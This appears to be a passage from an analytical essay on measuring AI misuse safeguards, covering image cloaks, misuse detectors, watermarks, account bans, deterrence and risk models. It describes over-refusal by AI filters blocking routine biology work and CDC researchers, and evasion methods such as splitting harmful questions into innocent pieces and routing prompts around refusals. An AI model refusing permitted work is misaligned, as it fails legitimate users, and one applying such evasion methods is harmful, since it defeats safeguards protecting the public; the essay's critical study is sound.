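Supporters of cloaks can accept all of this and still call cloaks successful if they make copying harder. The Glaze team compares cloaks to spam filters and antivirus software, which are useful even though attackers regularly get past them. This is the same criterion as judging a chatbot's safeguards by how hard they are to circumvent, except that the artist applies the protection instead of the developer.

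Protection seems to add little work for a single imitator. On the hardware that Hönig and colleagues used, noisy upscaling took 217 seconds per picture, or about 65 minutes for the 18 pictures in a training set. Glaze took about four minutes to cloak each picture. The graphics cards differed, so the comparison is loose, but the artist apparently uses about as much computing time as the imitator. The imitator must also know that the cloak exists and how to remove it, which may be enough to stop a casual user. None of these studies measured how many people would give up.

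*Nightshade* (2023) applies the argument to companies that train on huge collections of internet pictures. Because developers can ignore opt-out lists, it presents its tool as a disincentive to training without permission. A treated picture teaches the generator false associations, and a few hundred can be enough to make it confuse a cat with a dog, according to Scientific American. *New Nightshade Tool Makes Art Into Poison for Generative AI Image Engines* (2024) reports that the tool's creators say the goal is "not to break models" but to make unlicensed training expensive enough that licensing becomes a viable alternative. In Axios' *"Poison pill" could sabotage AI trained with unlicensed images* (2023), Ben Zhao, one of the creators of Glaze and Nightshade, spoke of imposing a price on developers and expected them to look for ways around it.

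Under this criterion, a protection tool can partly succeed even though LightShed detects treated pictures almost perfectly. The Nightshade paper counts detection as useful because a company that spots a treated picture may leave it out of the training data, which is what the artist wanted. But the LightShed paper reports that LightShed can also restore the picture. A company can then discard the picture or clean it, and will presumably do whichever costs less.

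Suppose cleaning takes 217 seconds per picture, as noisy upscaling did, and an hour on a graphics card costs $1. Cleaning would then cost about 6 cents per picture, or about $600,000 for ten million. Licensing them at $1 each would cost $10 million, so the company would clean the pictures instead, or discard them if they were worth less than 6 cents each to it. A licence would have to cost less than 6 cents to compete. These prices are invented, and scanning a whole collection for treated pictures would add to the bill. To test the economic argument, researchers would have to measure the cost of detecting and cleaning pictures at scale and compare it with actual licence prices. Tests of whether Nightshade corrupts a generator don't measure either of these costs.

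The same calculation should include the effects on the artist. Cloaking takes time, makes the picture slightly worse, and can change what artists decide to publish. Of the surveyed artists who posted work online, 53% had reduced or removed it because of AI imitation or expected to, and 55% of those thought this would significantly hurt their careers. A cloak that persuades them to keep posting could preserve a good deal of income. But Hönig and colleagues worry that an artist who trusts a weak cloak may publish work they would otherwise have kept offline.

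## How often misuse is detected

A company that runs a chatbot can keep watching its users, so its safeguards can succeed even after a harmful request gets through, provided the company notices in time to act. An artist who has posted a cloaked picture, by contrast, gets no warning when somebody defeats the cloak. Anthropic relied on monitoring when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It thought preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible, and aimed to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them at scale.

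How soon a developer must detect misuse depends on how long the misuse takes. If it has a 10% chance each day of detecting a particular misuser, it will detect about 41% of five-day projects before they finish, and about 96% of thirty-day projects. Detection is therefore a reasonable criterion of success for misuse such as weapons development, but a poor one for fake sexual images, which take seconds to make and can do harm the same day.

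### True and false positives

A detector usually scores each message or account and flags those above a threshold. Its true positive rate is the share of real misuse that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. The same definitions apply to the judge in a jailbreak benchmark, but a detector's false positives affect real users.

Lowering a detector's threshold raises both its true positive rate and its false positive rate. A detector that flagged everybody would have a true positive rate of 100%, so the claim that a detector "catches 95% of misuse" means little without its false positive rate. Researchers therefore often fix the false positive rate at a level the operator could tolerate, such as 0.1%, and compare how much misuse different detectors find.

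The measured detection rate also depends on what counts as a flag. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested three Claude models as screeners of biological sequences, some of which were toxins. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 82.8% of the toxins and 37.6% of the harmless sequences, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76.4% and 6.6%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. Counting refusals as hazard warnings, instead of leaving them out, changed the true positive rate by a factor of about ten. Neither rule is clearly right, because a refusal keeps the model from helping but doesn't show that the model examined the sequence.

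### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users and 100 of them are malicious. A detector catches 95% of malicious users and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It flags 95 malicious users and about 10,000 innocent ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct despite its low error rates.

A second review can help a great deal. In the table, a hypothetical reviewer looks only at flagged users, confirms 90% of the malicious ones, and wrongly confirms 1% of the innocent ones. In the last row, the reviewer also repeats one in five of the detector's mistakes about innocent users.

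| Stage | Malicious users | Innocent users | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the detector | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Confirmed by an independent reviewer | about 86 | about 100 | 46% |
| Confirmed by a reviewer who shares some of the detector's errors | about 86 | about 2,080 | 4% |

*Agentic Security* (2026), which concerns AI systems that test computer security, gives the general formula. Let Ω be the odds that a user is malicious before any test, here about 1 to 100,000. Each stage has a likelihood ratio Λ, its true positive rate divided by its false positive rate. For two independent stages, the share of confirmed flags that are right is

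ΩΛ₁Λ₂ / (1 + ΩΛ₁Λ₂).

The detector's ratio is 0.95 / 0.001 = 950 and the reviewer's is 0.9 / 0.01 = 90. Together they multiply the odds by 85,500, to nearly even. In *BioFirewall*, the ratio was 11.5 for Opus 4.8's refusals and 2.2 for Sonnet 5's. Signals that weak are of little use for finding one user in 100,000 without other supporting evidence.

In this example, the reviewer's independence matters more than its accuracy. If both stages use the same model with different instructions, they tend to fail on the same cases, and *Agentic Security* calls this setup "one detector with extra latency". A human reviewer would probably make different mistakes from a program, but at ten minutes per case, 10,000 flags would take about 1,700 hours to review. The second stage also misses nine or ten of the malicious users that the first stage flagged.

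Companies screen content in two stages partly to save computing. In Constitutional Classifiers++, Anthropic's improved system, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) run the expensive classifier only on content that a cheaper one has flagged. They note that the first stage of a similar OpenAI system checks only whether the content concerns biology. Such a stage also flags every biology student's questions about the subject, so the second stage must do nearly all the work of recognising misuse.

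### Single messages and whole accounts

A filter's false positive rate can be much higher per user than per message. If a filter wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages, and its errors are independent, a user who sends 1,000 harmless messages has a 63% chance of at least one wrong flag. A company that banned users after a single flag would soon lose many ordinary customers.

Judging messages one at a time also misses misuse that no single message reveals. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025), the newer version of the covert-adversary study mentioned earlier, gives the example of the man who detonated a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He asked ChatGPT whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, among other questions, but did not ask how to build a bomb.

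Their benchmark contains 50 multiple-choice biology questions that well-guarded models refuse, plus some on cybersecurity. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the biology questions correctly when asked directly. The best of four ordinary jailbreaks raised this to 18.7%, and splitting each question into several innocent-looking requests raised it to 50.6%. Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses, but guessing probably doesn't explain the gap between the two kinds of attack. On models that refused less, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, ordinary jailbreaks worked at least as well as splitting the questions.

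Brown and colleagues then tested whether detectors could tell these requests from similar ones with no harmful purpose. They report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A detector that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1.

| Detector | What it judged | AUC, ordinary jailbreaks | AUC, spread-out misuse |
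|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Single messages | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| The same, trained on examples of the attacks | Single messages | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| The same, trained on examples of the attacks | Accounts | – | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 70B | Single messages | – | 0.71 |
| Llama 3 70B | Accounts | – | 0.86 |

The account-level detectors kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious messages and judged them together. This helped the larger model much more than the smaller one, presumably because the larger one was better at recognising patterns across messages. But when harmful requests made up a small share of an account's traffic, false positives rose considerably for every detector.

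An AUC of 0.86 is also less impressive than it looks, because it covers all possible thresholds, including many that would flag far too many people. If the scores of harmful and harmless accounts followed normal curves of equal width, a detector with this AUC would catch about 21% of misusers at a false positive rate of 1%, and about 6% at 0.1%. Real scores may be distributed differently, but a company with millions of users would need to know the share of misusers caught at a very low false positive rate, which the AUC doesn't give.

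The test may be harder than real use because its harmless messages all came from questions on hazardous subjects, which most people don't ask chatbots about. But it may also be easier, because the users were simulated and Brown and colleagues assumed that the company could trace every request to one person. That assumption fails when someone uses several accounts or several companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes threat actors who use different models at different points in their work, so that each company sees only part of it.

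Judging accounts over time also requires the company to keep records. Anthropic stores all traffic on Fable 5 for 30 days, partly to find attacks that run across many requests. This policy made outside testing of the model harder, because some independent evaluators responded by withholding their confidential test questions from it, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

### Watermarks

Watermarks apply the detection criterion to content instead of users, and succeed if others can later recognise an image as AI-made. *SynthID-Image* (2025) describes Google DeepMind's system for doing this at internet scale. An encoder adds the watermark after a generator has made the image, and a decoder checks for it later. Because watermarking is separate from generation, the system works with any image model. The watermark is part of the image itself, unlike a label in the file's metadata, which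 software often strips by accident.

The paper treats deciding what counts as a positive, and when the decoder should abstain, as a separate problem. Abstentions affect the figures in the same way as refusals in *BioFirewall*. A decoder that abstains on heavily edited pictures could have very low error rates on the rest, so reports should give the share of abstentions alongside the detection rate.

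Ordinary editing, such as compression or cropping, can damage a watermark, and detection can then fall quickly. As a simplified example, suppose a watermark consists of 100 hidden bits. An unmarked picture matches each bit by chance half the time, so requiring at least 66 matches gives a false positive rate of about 0.1%, and requiring at least 74 lowers it to about one in a million.

| Bits still readable correctly after editing | Detected, 0.1% false positives | Detected, one in a million |
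|---|---|---|
| 90% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 75% | 98% | 64% |
| 65% | 46% | 4% |

The example shows why the detection rate for untouched pictures is a poor guide to the rate for edited ones, and why the two should be compared at the same false positive rate. Real watermarks may work differently, and editing may damage neighbouring bits together. The stricter threshold may be necessary on a large platform. If the platform checked 100 million human-made pictures, a false positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly label 100,000 of them as AI-made, while a rate of one in a million would mislabel 100.

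Even a perfect watermark decoder would not detect misuse, because most AI-made pictures are harmless. A platform can use the decoder to learn where a picture came from, but someone still has to decide whether the picture deceives or injures anyone. A missing watermark is also weak evidence that a picture is genuine, since many generators don't add one.

### The cost of false alarms

Some benchmarks measure both harmful answers and wrongly refused requests. Scale AI's *Fortress* pairs each harmful request with a harmless one on a similar topic, such as a request for a plan to repeat a crime and a request for a history of that crime. For each harmful request, experts wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about what a dangerous answer would contain. Three AI judges answer each question by majority vote, and the risk score is the average percentage of "yes" verdicts. The over-refusal score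 is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. Its results date from September 2025, so most of the models tested are old.

| Model | Risk score | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.96 | 21.07% |
| o3 | 16.01 | 7.42% |
| Claude 4 Opus (thinking) | 24.76 | 1.89% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30.41 | 13.16% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.39 | 0.49% |

Safer models often refused more harmless requests, but Claude 3.5 Haiku did worse than o3 on both risk and over-refusal, so a better safeguard could have reduced both. Scale AI ranks models by risk alone, which puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet level with o3 even though Sonnet refused nearly three times as many harmless requests. Comparisons with o3 call for caution because it was also one of the three judges. The 21% refusal rate does not apply to everyday conversation, because the harmless requests were designed to resemble harmful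 ones.

*ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) extends the paired design to English and Korean, with 1,235 harmful requests set in American or Korean contexts. *RefusalBench* (2026) gives 19 models the same biology task three times, changing only the biological target and its risk class, so the wording of the task can't explain a change in a model's response.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tested 16 combinations of models and the software that runs them as agents. They missed many concealed threats and also refused a significant share of routine research tasks. The companies' filters blocked so many requests that the agent itself could assess the danger in only a fraction of the runs.

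An average false positive rate can hide a much higher rate for a small group of users. When Sharma and colleagues tested the original Constitutional Classifiers, the filters wrongly flagged 1.50% of questions from an easier chemistry test but 26.05% from a much harder one. A working chemist's requests are probably more like the harder questions. At a fixed level of robustness, larger filters generally made fewer of these mistakes, so the false positive rate may partly depend on how much computing power the company is willing to use.

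Anthropic openly accepted this burden with Fable 5. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, because misuse could be catastrophic and the alternative was to delay the release. The safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, though the rate must have been far higher for biologists. Blocked requests went to a less capable model, so a false alarm usually meant a weaker answer instead of no answer.

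In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the filter and reported about 85% fewer biology-related switches to the weaker model. This is a large gain for people with questions about symptoms or lab results. But a filter also triggers less often if the company raises its threshold, so the 85% figure doesn't measure how much more accurate the filter became. Anthropic says the new filter distinguishes harmless from risky questions better and still "generally" triggers for harmful ones, but it doesn't report how often the filter misses them. Without that rate, outsiders can't tell whether the company reduced false alarms while keeping the same level of protection or accepted somewhat more risk.

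#### The blocked disease researchers

In one reported false alarm, Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) who were working with information about pathogens during a hantavirus outbreak, according to Constantin, who draws on a Wall Street Journal report. Constantin doesn't say how many researchers were affected, what they asked, or whether the blocks delayed any work.

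The outbreak is well documented. Axios' *Hantavirus response stokes questions about CDC* (2026) reports that the CDC began to evacuate 17 Americans in May 2026 after an outbreak on a cruise ship. It is less clear how CDC staff were using Claude. NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic's Claude* reports that the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the CDC, disabled its employees' access to Claude, apparently before the outbreak. Researchers could have had access some other way, such as through outside partners or personal accounts, so the two reports don't necessarily conflict.

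In *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*, an anonymous user, pell, described asking Claude Opus 4.7 how it would develop a hantavirus vaccine and getting a notice that a safety filter had paused the chat. Fable 5's very broad filter is unlikely to be the cause, since Anthropic released that model only in June. One user's post is thin evidence, so the episode is best treated as a credible but unconfirmed example of the kind of mistake that would affect disease researchers, who have the best reasons to ask such questions.

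### Misuse that nobody counts

A company knows how many accounts it flagged but not how many misusers it missed, so it can't calculate its true positive rate from its own records. If it bans 50 accounts one month and 100 the next, misuse may have doubled, or the detector may have improved.

One way to estimate how much misuse goes undetected is to plant simulated misusers in the traffic and count how many the detector finds. The result applies to misuse that resembles the simulation. Another way is to compare two detectors. Suppose one finds 60 misusers, the other finds 40, and 20 appear on both lists. The second detector found a third of the people on the first list, so if the two work independently, it probably found about a third of all misusers. Since it found 40, there would be about 120 in total. The two lists together contain 80 people, so about 40 escaped both. But if both detectors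 find the same obvious cases and miss the same careful ones, the number who escaped will be larger.

Sometimes even a full investigation can't settle whether a flag was right. Anthropic wrote in its September 2026 report, quoted in Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, that harmful and beneficial uses of biology are often hard to distinguish. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* describes a scientist who wanted help with research that would make a virus more harmful, apparently for work at a military institute. Such research can lead to vaccines, and Anthropic did not know whether anyone meant to turn it into a weapon. A study that counted this case as a true positive would be measuring agreement with the company's policy on suspicious research, which may be sensible, rather than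 how often the company identified real weapons projects.

A flag also matters only if someone acts on it soon enough. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, again drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI suspended the accounts of users who had asked how to make poisons or biological weapons. OpenAI did not tell the authorities about any of the cases, and the law did not require it to. Some of the users had already received step-by-step instructions that OpenAI employees thought a high school biology student could follow. OpenAI could count these accounts as detected misuse, but the suspensions came too late to keep the instructions from those users.

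## Whether misusers are deterred

Suspending an account after the user already has the instructions can still prevent harm if it persuades that user, or others who hear of it, not to try misuse in the future. Deterrence is a change in what people attempt. Blocking a request is not enough to show deterrence, because the person did try and may try again. People who return a month later under another name have only been delayed, and those who take the same request to a different tool have been displaced.

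A company can easily mistake people moving elsewhere or waiting to return for people being deterred. Suppose 100 people a month ask a chatbot for help with fraud, the company starts banning them, and soon only 30 a month still ask. Of the other 70, perhaps 25 have given up, 30 use another model, and 15 are waiting to return with new accounts. The company sees a 70% fall in the number of people asking, but only 25 of the original 100 were deterred.

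### Counting bans

Every six months, Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it has banned. OpenAI and Google mostly describe individual cases. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two clusters of banned accounts without giving their size, and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) gives no total for the malicious accounts Google disabled.

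The figures below come from successive editions of Anthropic's transparency page: *Platform Security* (2025), *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), a later edition covering the second half of 2025, and *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
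| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans fell by more than a third in early 2025 and rose almost eightfold in early 2026. Anthropic gives no reason for the rise. Misuse may have grown, if only because more people use the product. Detection may have improved, or the company may have started banning on weaker evidence. The jump in successful appeals is consistent with bans on weaker evidence, but more generous reviewers would also cause it.

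The listed grounds for a ban also changed. For the first half of 2025, Anthropic listed only its Usage Policy. The next edition added the company's terms of service and its rule against use from unsupported countries. That wording was in place six months before the big rise, so it can't be the whole explanation, but Anthropic may have begun enforcing the country rule more strictly later.

Ineffective bans can also raise the number of bans, because people who aren't deterred come back and get banned again. If a company catches every misuser, and each returns with probability *r* after every ban, the average number of bans per person is 1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1/(1 − *r*). With 1,000 misusers, the company would eventually record 2,000 bans if each round of bans deterred half the people banned (*r* = 0.5), and 10,000 if it deterred only a tenth (*r* = 0.9).

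Some people do use many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report covering December 2025 to August 2026, describes one person producing fake news in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 accounts. The Chinese AI company Moonshot accessed Claude through a network of 5,380 accounts. Even that network is less than 0.1% of the 11.4 million bans, so these examples don't explain the total. The report also describes a political hacker who worked for a month entirely on stolen access keys. Cutting off a stolen key inconveniences its owner, but the thief can switch to another.

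Very little is public about most of the banned accounts. Anthropic examined 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. These were a small subset of its bans over the period, chosen because they had enough detail for a thorough assessment.

### After a refusal or a ban

One of Anthropic's cases covers the same operator before and after a ban. In May 2026, the company's biology filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for the military institute's virus research mentioned earlier. The request came from a platform that gave dozens of life scientists in countries Anthropic doesn't serve covert access to AI models. Anthropic banned the associated accounts and worked with partners to take down the network that relayed the traffic.

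The operator returned within days and was soon using subscriptions under new identities to develop the platform. The platform now sent biology prompts to other companies' more permissive models. A test of the new version failed if any prompt that Claude would normally refuse reached Claude. The virus research also continued, and Claude helped edit some of its written results. The ban did not deter the operator, and it may have left Anthropic less able to see what the scientists were asking.

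*Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a similar outcome. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. If the user had stopped using ChatGPT after the refusal, OpenAI might have had no way to tell whether the refusal had stopped the campaign.

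Many misusers change their approach after a refusal and keep using the model. Anthropic reports that when Claude refused to help build parts of an election-manipulation platform in Malaysia, the operator negotiated milder wording and kept building towards the same capability. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian developer of spying tools, but its safeguards were less consistent when the developer split the work into smaller pieces.

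These cases probably make deterrence look rarer than it is. Anthropic selected them as its most notable and novel, and someone who gives up after one refusal would never become a case study. But some failures of deterrence are also missed, because a company can only count a return if it recognises the person. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) reports that the company banned a network in Cambodia and took steps to make it harder for the scammers to regain access, but doesn't say whether any of them came back.

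Companies can fill some of this gap by sharing what they find. In October 2025, OpenAI described a likely Russian influence operation that had returned to its platform and was writing video prompts apparently meant for other companies' models. Anthropic found a Kenyan political campaign on Claude after OpenAI told it about repeat offenders on ChatGPT. Neither case shows that a ban caused the group to move to another company's model, since many groups use several models from the start.

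### What would count as evidence

To study deterrence, researchers have to estimate what people would have attempted without the measure. The cleanest way is to randomly assign people who make a harmful request to get either a warning or an ordinary refusal, then record who tries again. Researchers can also count attempts every week for long enough before and after a policy change to see whether the trend altered. Comparing the results with a country or product that kept the old policy helps to rule out coincidence. Four half-yearly ban totals are far too few to show a trend, and they count the company's actions instead of people's attempts.

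Researchers can also ask offenders why they stopped. Surveys can reveal motives that logs can't, such as fear of arrest or loss of interest. But people who have committed crimes have reasons to lie, and those who answer may not be typical of offenders.

Studies of other online harms have used the first two designs. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) examined "booter" services, which customers pay a few tens of dollars a month to knock websites and online gamers offline. It used a regression model to test whether attacks fell after police action, drawing on five years of attack records, mostly from sensors that pose as the vulnerable machines these services exploit.

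| Intervention | What happened to attacks |
|---|---|
| Publicised court cases | No consistent effect |
| Closing a single service | Significant but short-lived falls |
| A large hacking forum closes its booter market | Lower for 13 weeks worldwide |
| FBI operation with seizures and arrests, December 2018 | About a third lower for at least 10 weeks |

For about six months from the end of 2017, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search advertisements telling people who looked for booters that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing while attacks on American ones kept rising. This is decent evidence that the advertisements deterred new customers, since a general slump in the market should have slowed attacks in both countries. It isn't conclusive, because the advertisements were aimed at attackers and the data only record where the victims were.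 Something else may also have changed in Britain that winter.

In the reThink project, from March 2022, the British version of Pornhub responded to searches for child sexual abuse material with a warning that the material is illegal, and in many cases with a chatbot that directed users to a confidential helpline. Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024), in *reThink Chatbot Evaluation*, report about 4.4 million warnings and a significant decline in these searches over the trial. The chatbot prompted 1,656 requests for more information and 490 visits to the helpline's website.

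The decline is encouraging, but a fall on one site doesn't show how many people stopped looking altogether. Some may have learned which words set off the warning, or gone to another site. The requests for help are firmer evidence that the messages changed what some people did, though there were fewer than four for every 10,000 warnings.

*Effects of Automated Messages on Internet Users Attempting to Access "Barely Legal" Pornography* (2022) reports an earlier experiment with a proper control group. Prichard, Wortley and colleagues set up a decoy site offering borderline but legal material and randomly assigned 419 visitors to see one of four warnings or none. Of the visitors who saw no warning, 73% tried to enter, compared with 38% to 52% of those who saw one, depending on the message. The most effective messages mentioned police tracing or possible illegality. Even the smallest reduction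 is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers measured only whether people tried to enter this site, so some who turned back may have found similar material elsewhere.

### What carries over to AI

The most useful lesson is that a short message shown as someone makes an attempt can change behaviour, at least among people who are curious or unsure of the law. A chatbot is well suited to delivering one. It could tell a user who asks for a fake nude image of a classmate that making it may be a crime. A company could test different wordings by randomly assigning them to users, much as Prichard and colleagues did. To measure the effect, the company would have to run the same detector, unchanged, on every group and link new accounts to old ones as well as it could. None of the threat reports described here contains such a test.

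The threat behind the message applies less well to chatbot users. Booter customers were breaking the law and could imagine a visit from the police. Many harmful requests to a chatbot aren't crimes in themselves, and the usual penalty is losing an account that takes minutes to replace. As reported earlier, OpenAI didn't tell the authorities about any of the users it suspended for asking about poisons and biological weapons. A warning about police tracing would be a bluff if companies never gave the police any information.

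Scam workers and state employees also differ from curious visitors to a website. According to OpenAI, some people in the Cambodian network may have been trafficked and forced to work there. A legal warning would do little to change their situation. An official ordered to run a propaganda campaign is unlikely to drop it because of a chatbot's warning.

Collier and colleagues could use sensors that belonged to neither the police nor the booters to count attacks. There is no comparable outside count of AI misuse. Each company sees only its own traffic, and nobody sees what people do with models they run on their own computers.

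### Displacement to open-weight models

Some banned users will switch to an open-weight model. Let *s* be the share of misusers who stop, *d* the share who move to another model, and *q* how useful that model is to them compared with the old one. The company sees misuse fall by *s* + *d*, but the true reduction is only

*s* + *d*(1 − *q*).

If 20% of misusers stop and 40% move to another model, the company can report a 60% fall in misuse of its own model. If the other model is 90% as useful to them, total misuse falls by 24%. If it is only 30% as useful, total misuse falls by 48%. In the worst case, nobody stops, 40% still move, and the other model is just as useful, so the company reports a 40% fall while total misuse hasn't changed.

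Displacement can therefore be a partial success. In another of Anthropic's cases, a researcher used Claude to plan work on adapting bird flu to mammals. Filters on the stronger models confined the researcher to Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5, two of the company's weakest. Anthropic's own estimate is that the help these models gave, over several weeks and thousands of messages, was mainly clerical. Whether or not that is accurate, pushing someone from a strong model to a weak one prevents some harm, and how much depends on the gap between them. That gap would shrink if open-weight models caught up, even if the company's safeguards stayed the same.

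How readily people would switch is uncertain. Security Affairs' *Google*, a summary of Google's findings, reports that most threat actors rely on established services because they can't build models of their own. This is weak evidence that they wouldn't switch, since people can use an open-weight model without building one. The effort people make to keep their access is better evidence. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes tools that automatically register and pool accounts, which insulates users from bans. One criminal group in Anthropic's report tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model, all without success. People presumably wouldn't make this effort if a free download worked as well for them.

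OpenAI's reports give mixed evidence on whether Chinese operators are deterred. The Chinese government's reported strategy for covert campaigns emphasises running Chinese open-weight models locally, yet the two clusters OpenAI banned in June 2026 had used ChatGPT, and OpenAI says it cannot determine why. Other misusers already have a substitute. Anthropic found a Chinese military researcher running a private model alongside Claude, and a weapons group in Yemen that had built simulation software that needs no outside AI service. A ban would probably slow such people down but not stop them.

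### Removing the least committed

Defenders of imperfect safeguards reply that most would-be misusers are not like this. Each extra obstacle, whether a refusal, an identity check or a week's wait for a new account, deters the least motivated, and a developer can do a lot of good without stopping everyone. Nightshade relies on similar reasoning in trying to make unlicensed training more expensive. The decoy-site experiment supports the idea, since a sizeable share of visitors turned back after seeing a single sentence on a screen, even though they could have ignored it with one click.

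The argument is strongest for the first few obstacles. For example, a group of misusers might include 90 casual ones, half of whom give up at each obstacle, and ten committed ones, 5% of whom give up at each.

| Obstacles | Casual misusers left | Committed misusers left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 | 45 | 9.5 | 54.5 |
| 2 | 22.5 | 9.0 | 31.5 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 8.1 | 13.8 |

Four obstacles remove 86% of the misusers but only about a fifth of the committed ones, who make up most of those left. The fourth removes only six people, compared with more than 45 for the first, but it may annoy as many legitimate users as the first did.

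Whether an 86% fall is a success depends on who causes the harm. With fake sexual images, a casual teenager can hurt a victim as badly as a determined stalker, so deterring most casual users prevents most of the harm. With biological weapons, the casual users would probably have failed anyway, and nearly all the danger may come from the eight people who are still trying.

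## Risk models and common standards

A mitigation that leaves eight determined people still trying could be good enough, depending on how long they will persist, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage a success would do. A risk model combines estimates of these factors with red-team results to calculate how much harm to expect from releasing an AI system. Clymer and colleagues published a detailed example based on their hypothetical company. Other groups have proposed simpler approaches, such as shared tests, a severity scale or a minimum level of protection.

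In Clymer and colleagues' version, the calculation supports a safety case whose main claim is that the safeguarded assistant adds no more than a stated amount of expected harm. That claim rests on three others: the assistant can add serious risk only by helping novices along one particular route, the expected harm along that route stays below the stated amount, and the safeguards stay in place for the life of the product.

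### From red-team hours to expected harm

Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents the route. The red team then produces the curves described earlier, which plot requests fulfilled against hours spent on evasion. Testers may start with the easiest requests, see a score after each submission, and use anything a novice could use, including jailbreaks bought on the black market. The company pays contractors bonuses for success, drops those who do much worse than the others, and makes sure that none owns shares in it. The aim is to make the red team more capable than real novices, so that its hours understate the time novices would need.

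The company measures the effect of bans separately, because testers who keep losing their accounts have less time to look for jailbreaks. In the main test it bans nobody, but it tells testers when they would have been banned and adds the time needed to get a new account to their total. A second red team measures that time by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods that testers can't use. If a tester spends 30 hours on evasion and would have been banned four times, and each new account takes ten hours, the company records 70 hours.

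The risk model needs seven inputs. Only the last comes directly from testing the safeguards.

| Symbol | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | Expected number of attempts per year | Experts |
| *D* | Expected damage from a successful attempt | Experts |
| *f*(*t*) | How attackers are distributed by the time *t* they will invest | Experts |
| *p*₀(*t*) | Chance of success after time *t* without the assistant | Experts |
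| *p*₁(*t*) | Chance of success after time *t* with the unsafeguarded assistant | Experts, using tests of the model's abilities |
| *Q* | Harmful requests an attacker makes per day with the unsafeguarded assistant | Experts, using the same tests |
| *E*(*r*) | Total time spent evading safeguards to get *r* requests fulfilled | Red team and ban test |

From these the company calculates *p*₂(*t*), the chance of success with the safeguarded assistant. An attacker using the unsafeguarded assistant needs *r*/*Q* days to make *r* requests. Safeguards add *E*(*r*) to that, so

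*p*₂(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*₁(*r*/*Q*).

For example, at three requests a day, 60 requests take 20 days. If evading the safeguards for those requests takes another 30 days, an attacker has the same chance of success after 50 days as someone with the unsafeguarded assistant has after 20.

The expected annual harm without the assistant (*R*₀) and with the safeguarded one (*R*₂) is then

*R*₀ = *aD* ∫ *p*₀(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t* and *R*₂ = *aD* ∫ *p*₂(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*.

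Each integral is an average chance of success, weighted by how many attackers invest each amount of time. The assistant's contribution to harm is *U* = *R*₂ − *R*₀, and the company compares *U* with its ceiling. (The paper prints the curve for the unsafeguarded assistant in the formula for *R*₀, evidently by mistake.)

### A worked example

In the following invented example, attackers fall into three groups, and getting past the safeguards takes eight weeks in total.

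| Time invested | Share of attackers | Success without AI | With unsafeguarded AI | With safeguarded AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 60% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 12 weeks | 30% | 1% | 5% | 1% |
| 40 weeks | 10% | 4% | 15% | 12% |
| Weighted average | | 0.7% | 3.6% | 1.5% |

The last column follows from subtracting eight weeks from each attacker's time. The first group has no time left, the second has four weeks, which give a 1% chance with unsafeguarded AI, and the third has 32 weeks, which give 12%. Unsafeguarded AI raises the average chance by 2.9 percentage points and safeguarded AI by 0.8, so the safeguards remove about 72% of the uplift.

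All of the remaining uplift comes from the most persistent tenth. The safeguards lower their uplift from 11 points to 8, a reduction of only 27%. A company that reported the 72% would be right on average but would overstate its protection against the people most likely to succeed.

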